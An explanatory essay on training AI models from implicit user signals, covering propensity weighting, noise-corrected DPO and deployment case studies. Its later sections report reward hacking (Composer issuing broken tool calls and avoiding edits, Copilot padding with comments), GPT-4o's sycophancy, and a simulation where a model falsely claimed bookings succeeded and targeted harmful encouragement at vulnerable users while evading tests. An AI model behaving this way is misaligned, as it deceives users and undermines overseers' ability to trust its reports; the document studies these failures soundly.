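Suppose a developer wants to use old clicks to judge a new ranking. One measure of a ranking is the sum of the ranks it gives to the relevant results, which is low when they are near the top. The developer doesn't know which results were relevant, only which ones users clicked. The method therefore adds up the new ranks of the clicked results, dividing each by the propensity at the rank where the user found it:

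$$\hat{\Delta} = \sum_{y \text{ clicked}} \frac{\text{rank}(y)}{p_{k(y)}}$$

If only one user in five looks at a result, each click on it counts as five, to make up for the users who would have clicked it if they had looked.

The proof that this works takes one line. Each result contributes to the sum with probability $p_{k(y)}\,r(y)$, so the propensities cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{\Delta}] = \sum_{y} p_{k(y)}\, r(y)\, \frac{\text{rank}(y)}{p_{k(y)}} = \sum_{y} \text{rank}(y)\, r(y)$$

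The right-hand side is the measure the developer wanted. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average. This method is called inverse propensity weighting.

For example, suppose every user looks at result X, which is ranked first, and one in five looks at result Y, which is ranked fifth. X is relevant to 30% of users and Y to 60%. In 1,000 searches, X gets about 300 clicks and Y about 120. The table compares the current order with one that swaps the two results, and lower scores are better.

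| Order | Score from raw clicks | Score from weighted clicks | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X first, Y fifth | 0.90 | 3.30 | 3.30 |
| Y first, X fifth | 1.62 | 2.10 | 2.10 |

The raw clicks support the current order, although Y is relevant to twice as many people. Weighting raises Y's count from 120 clicks to 600, and the weighted clicks support the opposite order.

The proof requires every relevant result to have some chance of being seen, because no weight can recover clicks that never happen. The propensities must also depend only on things the developer records. They only have to be correct relative to one another, since multiplying all of them by the same number doesn't change the order of the rankings.

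The clicks themselves can be unreliable, since users may click irrelevant results or ignore relevant ones they have seen. Joachims and colleagues prove that the method still finds the best ranking with enough data, provided that users are more likely to click relevant results than irrelevant ones, and that the probability of a click is the same for all relevant results and the same for all irrelevant ones.

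Weighting makes estimates less precise, however. In the example, chance would typically move Y's click count up or down by about 10. After weighting, it would move Y's count by about 51 and X's by 14. A common remedy, called clipping, sets a minimum propensity so that no single click counts too heavily. This reduces variance but reintroduces a little bias.

### Tests of the method

Joachims and colleagues measured propensities by randomly swapping the top result with one further down and comparing how often users clicked the same result in each position. Its relevance doesn't change with position, so the ratio of the click rates gives the ratio of the propensities.

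They did this for seven days on a search engine for scientific articles, using the top 21 ranks. The lowest propensity was about 0.12 times that of the top rank. They then trained one ranking on about 7,200 weighted clicks collected over 21 days, and another on the same clicks without weights. In live tests that mixed results from two rankings, users preferred the weighted ranking to the engine's hand-tuned one in 87 searches and preferred the hand-tuned one in 48, with 83 ties. Against the ranking trained on unweighted clicks, the weighted ranking won 95 searches and lost 60, with 102 ties.

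Simulations helped explain the advantage. The researchers generated clicks from a collection of human relevance ratings and made about a third of them fall on irrelevant results. As the number of clicks grew, the weighted method came to perform almost as well as a ranking trained on all the ratings. The unweighted method hardly improved, as we would expect if bias causes most of its errors. With few clicks, though, the unweighted method did better, because chance variation affected the weighted one more.

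The propensity estimates also didn't have to be very accurate, and even mediocre ones were better than none. Overestimating small propensities did little harm, but underestimating them was riskier because it gave a few clicks enormous weight.

### Propensities for edits and retries

The propensity of an edit is the chance that a user who would want to change a passage reads it and changes it where the software can log the change. Suppose a model makes a mistake in the opening of 20% of its letters and in the closing of another 20%. All users read the opening, but only a quarter read to the end. If users fix every mistake they see, 1,000 letters will produce 200 edits to openings and 50 to closings. Dividing each count by its propensity, 1 for openings and 0.25 for closings, gives 200 in both cases, which is the actual number of mistakes in each.

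A developer can measure this propensity by swapping only if the same text can be shown in different places, as with a list of tips whose order doesn't matter. If the software shuffles the list and users edit the same kinds of tips 4% of the time in first place and 1% in eighth, an edit in eighth place should count four times as much as one in first. Most text can't be shuffled like this. For example, moving the closing of a letter to the top would create a new mistake.

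Developers may also be able to use experiments they have already run. Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions*, observed that when a search company tests several ranking systems, some results appear at different ranks in each. If each system receives the same mix of searches, these differences work like random swaps. A chat company could similarly use a test that randomly assigned users to two layouts with the same model. A higher edit rate in one layout would then reflect a higher propensity to edit rather than worse answers.

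For a retry, the propensity is the chance that a user who dislikes an answer presses regenerate, which probably depends more on the person than on the text. Search has a similar problem because people examine more results on some devices, for some kinds of query, or out of habit. In *Ranker-agnostic Contextual Position Bias Estimation*, Barbany Mayor, Di Benedetto and colleagues (2021) point out that estimating this separately for each user is impractical, and very uncertain for anyone with a short history. Instead, they train one neural network to predict how likely the user is to look at each position, given the context. A second network predicts relevance, and training alternates between the two until together they explain the clicks. This method needs no randomisation, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best explanation.

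For some users, the propensity is zero. If someone never presses regenerate, or makes all their edits in a mail program, the log never records what they dislike. Giving more weight to other users' actions then helps only if those users have similar tastes.

Retries made out of curiosity are harder to handle. Let $d$ be the probability that the user dislikes an answer, $t$ the propensity to retry a disliked answer and $c$ the probability of retrying an acceptable one. Dividing the retry rate by the propensity gives

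$$\frac{d\,t + (1-d)\,c}{t} = d + (1-d)\,\frac{c}{t}$$

If nobody retries out of curiosity, the weighted estimate equals $d$, the share of answers users dislike. But suppose users dislike 10% of answers and retry 5% of the rest out of curiosity. The estimate is then 19% for people who retry half of the answers they dislike and 55% for people who retry only a tenth of them. Weighting therefore exaggerates the effect of curiosity most for people who rarely retry answers they dislike.

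If $c/t$ were the same everywhere, the result on noisy clicks would still mean that the order of the answers is preserved. But MiniMax found that retries cluster at turning points in a story, which suggests that $c/t$ varies. A high retry rate for confession scenes could come from bad answers or from curiosity, as could the overall rate at Chai. No weighting scheme can separate the two unless the product records why people retry.

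### When only one kind of label is reliable

The search estimator only adds up clicks, so it doesn't need labels for irrelevant results. A reward model that classifies answers as good or bad needs examples of both, but many actions provide evidence for only one. A user who copies an answer probably likes it, but not copying it doesn't necessarily mean they dislike it.

ImplicitRM, the method that Wang and colleagues developed for copies, estimates two probabilities for each answer: $a$, that the user likes it, and $t$, that a user who likes it will copy it. If nobody copies the answer, the chance that the user liked it anyway is

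$$P(\text{liked} \mid \text{not copied}) = \frac{a(1-t)}{1 - at}$$

Suppose users like 70% of a model's factual answers and 70% of its casual replies. They copy 80% of the factual answers they like but only 10% of the casual replies they like. This formula gives an uncopied factual answer a 32% chance of having been liked, and an uncopied casual reply a 68% chance. ImplicitRM trains the reward model on these probabilities instead of labeling every uncopied response bad, and updates its estimates as training continues.

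Wang and colleagues tested the method on three datasets of rated answers, hiding the ratings and simulating copies. The table shows each reward model's score for predicting the true ratings. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label uncopied answers bad | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
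| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Best earlier method for one-sided labels | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Inverse propensity weighting barely helped, and it made predictions worse on HelpSteer. Wang and colleagues explain that such weighting methods still treated uncopied answers as bad. Their own method helped most when users rarely copied answers. On UltraFeedback, its lead over the simplest method shrank from about 0.65 when users copied 10% of the answers they liked to about 0.10 when they copied 90%.

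These results may not carry over to real logs. The simulation appears to have given every liked answer the same chance of being copied, so it didn't reproduce differences like the one between factual answers and conversation. The proof that the method is unbiased also assumes the estimated probabilities are correct, and estimating them correctly is the difficult part. If users copy 7% of certain answers, they may like 70% and copy a tenth of those, or like 10% and copy seven tenths of those. Telling these cases apart requires assumptions about which features of a text affect liking and which affect copying.

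In *CausalRM*, Wang, Pan and colleagues combine propensity weights with a correction for wrong labels. They apply the method to clicks, copies and upvotes, and point out that people are more likely to give feedback on answers they feel strongly about. They report improvements of 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench. These are safety benchmarks, which mainly test how a model handles harmful requests, so the gains are only weak evidence that the method recovers what people like in an email or a story.

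### Randomising what users see

Randomisation can remove the need to estimate propensities. FairPairs, a search method designed by Radlinski and Joachims, divides the list of results into neighbouring pairs, starting from either the first or the second result, and swaps the two results in each pair with a probability of 50%. A click on the lower result in a pair counts as a vote for it over the one above.

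Suppose results F and G are neighbours. Each can win a vote only when it is below the other, and each order occurs equally often, so any effect of the lower place applies equally to both. If F gets 60 votes in 500 searches and G gets 40 in another 500, F is probably the better result.

This also solves the reversed-ranking problem, because votes can support the existing order as well as contradict it. Radlinski and Joachims prove that with enough data on every pair, an algorithm that contradicts as few votes as possible will find the ideal ranking, if one exists. Searchers should hardly notice the reordering, because no result moves by more than one place.

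The proof assumes that clicks depend on how relevant the results are, not on which documents they are. This assumption fails if people skip papers they have already read. The proof also assumes that a result's relevance affects clicks on it more than the relevance of the result above it does.

Radlinski and Joachims checked the second assumption by sometimes moving the fiftieth result into the top eight, across 44,399 searches of the archive of academic papers. Users clicked the lower result in a pair much less often when it was the moved one. They also clicked the lower result slightly less often when the moved one was above it, perhaps because a poor result made them give up. This second effect was much smaller than the first, as the method requires.

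In chat, sampling already provides some of this randomness, because when one model writes both answers in a retry pair, either could have come first. But the pair exists only if the user pressed regenerate, so the data leave out most of the answers people were happy with.

A developer can fill that gap by showing a random sample of users a second answer, whether or not they asked for one, side by side with the first in random order. If the software does this for 1% of prompts, every first answer has a 1% chance of being compared, however good it is. The data will then include cases where the first answer was good and the second was worse.

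The developer knows only the probability of showing a comparison, not the probability that a user will respond to it. If people ignore pairs that look alike and respond when one answer is obviously better, the sample will overstate the differences between answers. Offering "about the same" as an option should help, but some people will still ignore the question. Each comparison also requires generating an extra answer, so a developer may prefer to use a small sample to correct a larger log.

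### Correcting for random errors

If a known share of labels is wrong at random, a developer can change the loss instead of collecting cleaner data. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, do this for preference pairs. Let $\varepsilon$ be the flip rate, the probability that a pair has its labels reversed. It must be below one half. Let $L$ be the ordinary DPO loss for a pair as labeled, and $L'$ the loss for the same pair with its labels exchanged. The corrected loss is

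$$\hat{L} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L - \varepsilon\,L'}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

To see why it works, consider a pair whose loss would be $L_0$ with the right label and $L_0'$ with the wrong one. The log contains the right label with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and the wrong one with probability $\varepsilon$, so the average corrected loss is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)L_0 - \varepsilon L_0'\big] + \varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)L_0' - \varepsilon L_0\big]}{1-2\varepsilon} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}\,L_0 = L_0$$

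The terms in $L_0'$ cancel, leaving the loss on clean data. For example, if the policy scores the better answer 0.5 points higher, the loss is 0.47 with the right label and 0.97 with the wrong one. At a flip rate of 20%, the corrected values are 0.31 and 1.14, respectively. Their average, weighted 80 to 20, is again 0.47.

The two corrected values are further apart than the original ones, and this is the cost of the method. The flips add a variance of

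$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,(L_0 - L_0')^2}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}$$

which grows rapidly as $\varepsilon$ approaches one half. Chowdhury and colleagues show that in a simplified setting, training needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as it would with clean labels.

| Share of pairs with the right label | Flip rate | Pairs needed for each clean pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.6 |
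| 0.82 | 0.18 | 2.4 |
| 0.68 | 0.32 | 7.7 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 100 |

The middle two rows show the accuracy of retry pairs in the threshold model when users retry 5% or 20% of acceptable answers out of curiosity. Training on these pairs would take about two and a half times as much data at the 5% rate and about eight times as much at 20%. A company with millions of retries a day could collect that much, but a small one might do better to buy a few thousand careful comparisons.

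Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, a small language model, to write positive film reviews using preference pairs, 40% of which they had randomly reversed. Another model scored the reviews for positive sentiment. Ordinary DPO reached an average score of 0.88, while the corrected version, rDPO, reached 0.99, the same as DPO on clean data. The correction also raised the score from 0.78 to 0.94 when they trained a separate reward model and then used reinforcement learning.

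They also tested an earlier method, conservative DPO, which adds a fraction of the reversed loss instead of subtracting it:

$$L_{\text{cons}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,L + \varepsilon\,L'$$

This method stops pushing two answers apart once the policy gives the labeled winner a $1-\varepsilon$ chance of being preferred, where $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate. With a flip rate of 20%, the target is 80% confidence in every label. This makes training more cautious but doesn't recover the training loss that clean labels would have given, and the method scored only 0.83 on the film reviews.

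### When errors depend on the answers

In the film review experiment, every pair was equally likely to have its labels reversed. But retry pairs are wrong much more often on hard prompts than on easy ones, so a single flip rate for the whole log would be too low for the hard prompts and too high for the easy ones. If the rate is too high, the corrected loss can keep falling as the policy pushes the two answers further apart, so training may exaggerate a real preference without limit.

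It is worse if users retry good answers more often than bad ones. Suppose people who ask for comic poems retry 30% of the funny ones because they want another, and 20% of the dull ones because they are disappointed. A retry pair always marks the later answer as better, so when a log pairs a funny poem with a dull one, it marks the dull one as better $0.3/(0.3+0.2) = 60\%$ of the time. If $s$ is the share of pairs that favour an answer, the corrected loss trains the policy towards a preference of

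$$\frac{s - \varepsilon}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

With a flip rate of 20%, the policy learns that people prefer the dull poem 67% of the time. The correction makes the error worse because it treats a consistent bias as a weak preference obscured by noise.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give each pair its own flip rate $\varepsilon_i$. If $p$ is the probability that the policy gives to the labeled preference, their loss is

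$$L_i = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_i)\,p + \varepsilon_i\,(1-p)\big]$$

A small model predicts $\varepsilon_i$ from the two answers' lengths, their likelihoods under the policy, and their DPO scores. Training alternates between this model and the policy.

The method, called FA-DPO, mainly changes how training handles surprising labels. If the policy gives a labeled preference only a 5% chance, ordinary DPO updates the policy toward that label with a weight of 0.95 out of 1. With an estimated flip rate of 20%, FA-DPO reduces the weight to 0.12, because a label that unexpected is more likely to be an error. At an estimated flip rate of 50%, it gives the pair no weight, and above that it trains on the reversed label.

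Xu and colleagues tested it by reversing pairs using a rule based on features of the answers, so certain kinds of pair were always wrong. The table shows how often a 1-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback ranked clean test pairs correctly.

| Pairs reversed | DPO | Conservative DPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 67.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 59.0% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
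| 40% | 51.9% | 53.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

With 40% of pairs reversed, rDPO did slightly worse than guessing, although it had done well with 40% of random flips in the film review experiment. FA-DPO's performance barely dropped, and it had a similar advantage on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. But the test favored FA-DPO because the rule that reversed the pairs had the same mathematical form as the model that predicted the flips, and used some of the same features. When trained on the original labels, FA-DPO ranked test pairs better than DPO, but a language model judged its answers to be no better than DPO's.

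In a real log, a developer can't easily tell a flipped label from an unusual preference. If people often choose the shorter answer, they may like brevity, or they may not have finished reading the longer one. Xu and colleagues' method is guaranteed to learn the right flip rates only if the policy already predicts true preferences accurately. The method also reduces the influence of correct labels that contradict the policy's current ranking, and the policy would often learn the most from those labels.

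### Users with different habits

Some users retry half of the answers they get, and others retry one in fifty. If a developer pools their labels, a topic that attracts frequent retriers will seem to have worse answers. One solution is to label each retry 1 and each answer left alone 0, then subtract each user's usual retry rate from their labels. A retry then scores 0.98 for the user who seldom retries and 0.50 for the frequent retrier. An answer left alone scores −0.02 and −0.50 respectively.

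This baseline is unreliable for new users. Someone who has retried one of two answers probably won't retry half of all future answers. A standard remedy is to add imaginary answers to the user's history, retried at the average rate. With 20 imaginary answers and an average retry rate of 20%, the estimate for this user is $(1 + 4)/(2 + 20)$, or 23%.

A high retry rate may also mean that a user gets worse answers, for example because they write in a language the model handles badly. Subtracting that user's baseline rate would then remove evidence of a real problem. Comparing users who make similar requests reduces this risk, but a developer can't completely separate a user's habits from the quality of the answers they get.

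Retry pairs don't need a baseline because both answers went to the same person. Active users still supply more of the pairs, so a model trained on these pairs will mostly learn what active users like. *InitGen* (2026) addresses this problem in an assistant that suggests queries to start a conversation. Very active users clicked more and left more records, which could give them too much influence on training. Adjusting the weight of each record for the user's activity raised the click-through rate by 5.7%. Giving more weight to the records that seemed most reliable raised it by a further 19.6%. Both gains are in clicks, so they don't show that less active users were more satisfied.

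### Checking the log against explicit ratings

The corrections for noise need a flip rate. Chowdhury and colleagues assume it is known, but in practice they try several values and keep the one that works best. A developer could measure it by comparing labels from the log with judgments users give when asked.

To audit retry pairs, the software could pick some at random, show the user both answers in random order and ask which is better. If the user's choice matches the preference inferred from the log in 68% of pairs, about 930 comparisons, a tiny number for a large product, would give that figure a margin of error of three percentage points.

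The users' judgments contain errors too. If they choose the wrong answer 10% of the time, independently of the errors in the log, the log's real accuracy is

$$\frac{0.68 - 0.10}{1 - 2 \times 0.10} = 0.725$$

At that accuracy, training would need about five times as much data as it would with clean labels, not eight.

An audit can also correct a biased average. Suppose a developer counts every answer without a retry as good, which makes 80% of 100,000 logged answers good. The developer then asks users to rate 1,000 of these answers, chosen at random. Users dislike 200 that were counted as good and like 50 that were counted as bad. The original estimate is therefore about 15 points too high, and the corrected estimate is 65%, with a margin of error of about three points.

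*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) applies this idea to training. It combines a large but biased set of preferences from language models with a smaller, more reliable set from people. The method also allows for differences in the kinds of answers the two sets contain. A retry log could replace the AI feedback, since retry data is also plentiful and biased.

The ratings have to come from a random sample of users, most of whom respond. Otherwise they may be as skewed as Chai's star ratings. A single average can also hide differences between kinds of request. Retry pairs might be 85% accurate for emails but 40% accurate for comic poems, in which case the poems need different treatment or should be left out. Measuring ten kinds of request separately to within three percentage points would take roughly ten times as many comparisons.

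This kind of audit can only find errors that users can recognise. For example, Kongsilp's simulated customer who wrongly believed the model had cancelled their flights would probably have rated it highly too.

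## What happened when deployed models were trained on these signals?

The most detailed public accounts of training on data from live users come from coding tools. Programmers react to a suggestion within seconds, and the code stays in the editor, where software can later check how much of it remains.

Cursor, a code editor built around AI models, has published two such accounts. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* that SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026 and renamed the editor Grok Build at the start of December.

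### Cursor's autocomplete model

Cursor started with Tab, the model that predicts a programmer's next change and shows it as a suggestion. It handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

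$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Training pushes Cursor's model to show suggestions that have at least a 25% chance of acceptance and to withhold the rest. The reward Cursor uses in practice also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model could then suggest changes elsewhere in the code.

The method is a policy gradient. If $s$ is the state of the code, $a$ what the model does and $R$ the reward, the direction that raises the average reward $J$ fastest is

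$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

so each update makes rewarded actions more likely and penalised ones less likely. The average has to be over actions of the current policy. Once an update changes the policy, the old log describes a different model, and Cursor has to release the new version to get fresh data. Each round took between one and a half and two hours.

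The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before. Nearly all of the improvement came from withholding suggestions they would have rejected, which reduces distractions but isn't evidence that the model writes better code.

### A new version every five hours

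Composer is Cursor's model for larger tasks, in which it reads files, runs commands and edits code on request. In 2026 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how the company trains it on users' responses:

1. Cursor serves the current version to people who use Auto, a setting that lets the editor choose the model.
2. The editor records how they respond, and Cursor's software converts the responses into rewards. One cycle draws on billions of tokens.
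3. The training system adjusts all of the model's weights in the direction the rewards imply.
4. The new version goes through a set of tests, including Cursor's own benchmark of coding tasks, to check that it hasn't become worse at something else.
5. If it passes, it replaces the old version and the cycle starts again.

The cycle takes about five hours. As with Tab, speed matters because almost all the data then comes from the model being trained. Each update needs a large batch because the reward is noisy. Jackson and colleagues expect that older data would also increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

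They compared the trained version of Composer 1.5 with the previous one in an A/B test:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The model's edit persists in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Delay | −10.3% |

These are small gains in the right direction, and persistence is a better measure than acceptance because it reflects what programmers later delete or rewrite. But Cursor gives no baselines or margins of error. It also doesn't publish the reward formula, so the first two measures may be close to what the model was training on. The third measure makes the others harder to interpret, because some of the fall in complaints could come from shorter waits. Chai's two-second delay shortened conversations without any change in the text.

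User responses are also only one part of Composer's training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a main training run that uses simulated coding sessions and rewards correct, concise and well-engineered code.

### Two ways to avoid a penalty

Training on live users led to reward hacking at least twice. The first case involved tool calls, the commands Composer issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer then began to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

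Training could produce the broken calls without any intention on Composer's part, though Jackson and colleagues describe them as deliberate. When Composer failed at a real attempt on a hard task, training made that attempt less likely, but examples with broken calls were dropped from the data, so those calls weren't penalized. Over many updates, broken calls became more likely on hard tasks because the alternatives became less likely. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data and counting them as failures.

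This is a version of the missing-data problem that propensity weights address in search, where users' habits determine which judgments are logged. Because the model's own behaviour determined that here, training could change which failures were missing.

The second case involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, so it could lose reward for bad code but not for code it never wrote. If a good edit earns 1, a bad one −1, and a question 0, then on a task where 40% of the model's edits are good, an attempt earns −0.2 on average and a question is the better choice. Questions are welcome when a request is ambiguous, but this reward never penalized asking too many. The share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor was monitoring that share, noticed the drop, and changed the reward.

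Tab's reward has the same structure, since showing nothing earns 0 and a bad suggestion earns a negative reward. In Tab, this incentive to show nothing is intentional. A programmer who is typing hasn't asked for anything and loses little if no suggestion appears. Someone who asks Composer to fix a bug wants an edit, so the same incentive makes Composer worse.

### What Copilot measures and what it trains on

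According to GitHub's *The road to better completions* (October 2025), the company optimised the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It now also counts accepted-and-retained characters, the text that programmers accept and don't later delete.

Acceptance rate and the number of characters that remain in the finished code can rank models differently. Suppose one model makes 100 suggestions of 5 characters each, and programmers accept 50 and keep all of them. Another makes 100 suggestions of 60 characters each, and programmers accept 30 but later delete a third of that text. The first model has the higher acceptance rate, 50% against 30%, but it contributes 250 characters to the finished code while the second contributes 1,200.

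With GitHub's new completion model, users accepted and kept 20% more suggested characters, and the acceptance rate rose by 12%. The model also responded 35% faster, so better text may not be the only reason for these gains.

GitHub uses these figures to decide which models to release, but it trains on different rewards. It rewarded the completion model for valid code in the project's style, relevance to the surrounding file, and saving the programmer work. An early version exploited the reward by padding its completions with comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments. Reward hacking therefore also happens when developers write the reward criteria themselves. Measuring retained characters might not have revealed the problem, since a pointless comment counts as retained if nobody deletes it.

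GitHub keeps the same separation for next edit suggestions, a Copilot feature that proposes changes anywhere in a file. It first trained the model on pull requests, the finished edits programmers submit for review. The model became too cautious and often suggested nothing, partly because pull requests don't show the half-finished steps. GitHub then trained it on edits recorded from staff volunteers as they worked, which gave better results. Later it added reinforcement learning, with a large reasoning model grading the suggestions. GitHub uses the rates at which programmers see, accept or hide suggestions only to compare a candidate model with the one already in use.

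The table gives the published changes for three releases in 2025 and for Cursor's Tab. The last column is the product of the first two, assuming that both are relative changes and that each version had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Implied number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot next edit, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
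| Copilot next edit, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot next edit, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1% |

In three of the four releases, the acceptance rate rose by about a quarter while the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. Programmers had complained about too many suggestions before the May release, and they hid suggestions less often after each release, so making fewer suggestions was probably an improvement. But acceptance rate alone can't distinguish a model that writes better suggestions from one that makes fewer of them. GitHub also found that some programmers want fewer suggestions, while others want them constantly.

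### Long conversations and controversial replies

Developers have looked for signs of quality in what chat users write next, because chat has no equivalent of code that stays in a file. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tested several such signs using the public logs of BlenderBot, a chatbot that Meta released for casual conversation. The logs contain 3.1 million of its messages from August 2022 to January 2023, along with the users' replies.

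For each sign, the researchers labelled BlenderBot's messages good or bad and trained a classifier to predict the label. They did not retrain the chatbot. Its 3-billion-parameter version wrote 20 candidate replies, and the classifier chose among them, much as Chai's reward model chose among four. Crowdworkers then compared the chosen replies with BlenderBot's ordinary ones, and a language model checked them for undesirable features. In the table, the lead is the percentage of comparisons a method won minus the percentage it lost.

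| A message counts as good if the user's next reply | Lead over ordinary replies | Asks for information | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (ordinary BlenderBot) | none | 32.5% | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| exists at all | −1.0 | 47.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| has at least 20 words | +12.0 | 46.0% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| isn't negative and has at least 5 words | +8.5 | 60.0% | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| is joyful and has at least 5 words | +9.5 | 49.0% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

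Choosing chatbot messages that kept people in the conversation produced the most controversial messages and no gain in quality. Pang and colleagues suggest that these messages provoked users into replying again. A long user reply isn't always a good sign either, since it may be a tirade against the chatbot. Joyful user replies were a safer signal, and using them halved the share of controversial messages while still improving the chatbot's answers. The researchers warn that selecting for joy could make a chatbot avoid serious subjects, such as a user's anger about an injustice.

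The percentages are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 messages per row. With samples of that size, the fall from 17.0% to 8.5% is unlikely to be chance, the rise to 24.5% is borderline, and the differences in unfriendliness could easily be chance. The optimisation was also mild, because picking the best of 20 replies can only select something BlenderBot might have written anyway, whereas reinforcement learning can change a model much more.

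### Training on hearts

Meta later tried the stronger method on its Meta AI assistant, whose users can attach a heart to a message. Han, Chen and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025) chose hearts because their meaning is clear and because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to return. A 10-point rise in the share of messages with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds that a user was still active in the second week. This is a correlation, and people who already liked the assistant may both give hearts and come back.

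Users put a heart on about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples, raising the share of hearted messages to 10%. Before using it for training, they checked it on ten versions of the assistant that Meta had already tested on users. The reward model's average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in how often people gave hearts.

The researchers then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on three rewards: helpfulness, safety and hearts. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, set the weight on hearts to 0, 0.1 or 0.3, and had random groups of users talk to each version. Compared with the version with a weight of 0, hearts were 9.7% more common at 0.1 and 28% more common at 0.3. Because the base rate was one heart per thousand messages, the 28% rise amounts to about three more hearts per 10,000 messages.

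The models' tone became noticeably more cheerful. With too much weight on hearts, the model also learned to add closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, so the reward model had evidently learned to associate goodbyes with hearts. The 0.95 correlation didn't reveal this problem because none of those ten versions had been trained on the heart reward. A reward model can rank ordinary models accurately and still give high scores to text that models produce only after being trained on its scores.

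Training on hearts also conflicted with other goals. People seldom give a heart to a refusal, so the reward model sometimes penalised correct refusals. Han and colleagues had little success filtering such cases out of the data and relied on the safety reward to counteract them. Safety scores still fell at both weights, and helpfulness fell more at the higher weight.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

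On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably increased sycophancy, because users can favour agreeable answers.

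A new reward doesn't need much weight to have this effect. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a candid one on the main reward and 3 points higher on ratings. If ratings make up 20% of the total, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points lower overall. At 30%, it scores 0.2 points higher, and training starts to encourage flattery. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published its weights. OpenAI also described its explanation as an early assessment and reported no test that removed one change at a time, so nobody outside the company can say how much the ratings contributed.

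The review process failed too. OpenAI's automated tests gave good results, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI decided to trust the users. Its A/B tests rely on thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. If users reward flattery in training, they will probably reward it in a test that measures the same reactions.

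OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. It later added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when A/B test results look good.

### Models trained on simulated approval

Months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed in simulation that such training can have more extreme effects. The researchers had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with ordinary safety training talk to users played by language models. They used the best- and worst-rated conversations as good and bad examples for KTO, then had the updated model talk to the users for another round.

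In one setting, the model tried to book a flight and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave low ratings when told about errors, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip. In another setting, users wanted encouragement for drug use, theft or violence, and the model learned to provide it. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

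The researchers then made most of the users in the therapy setting give sensible feedback. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and give it only to them. This would barely change an average over all users, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also often missed it. Mixing safety examples into the training improved test scores more than behaviour. Having another model filter out bad conversations helped more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

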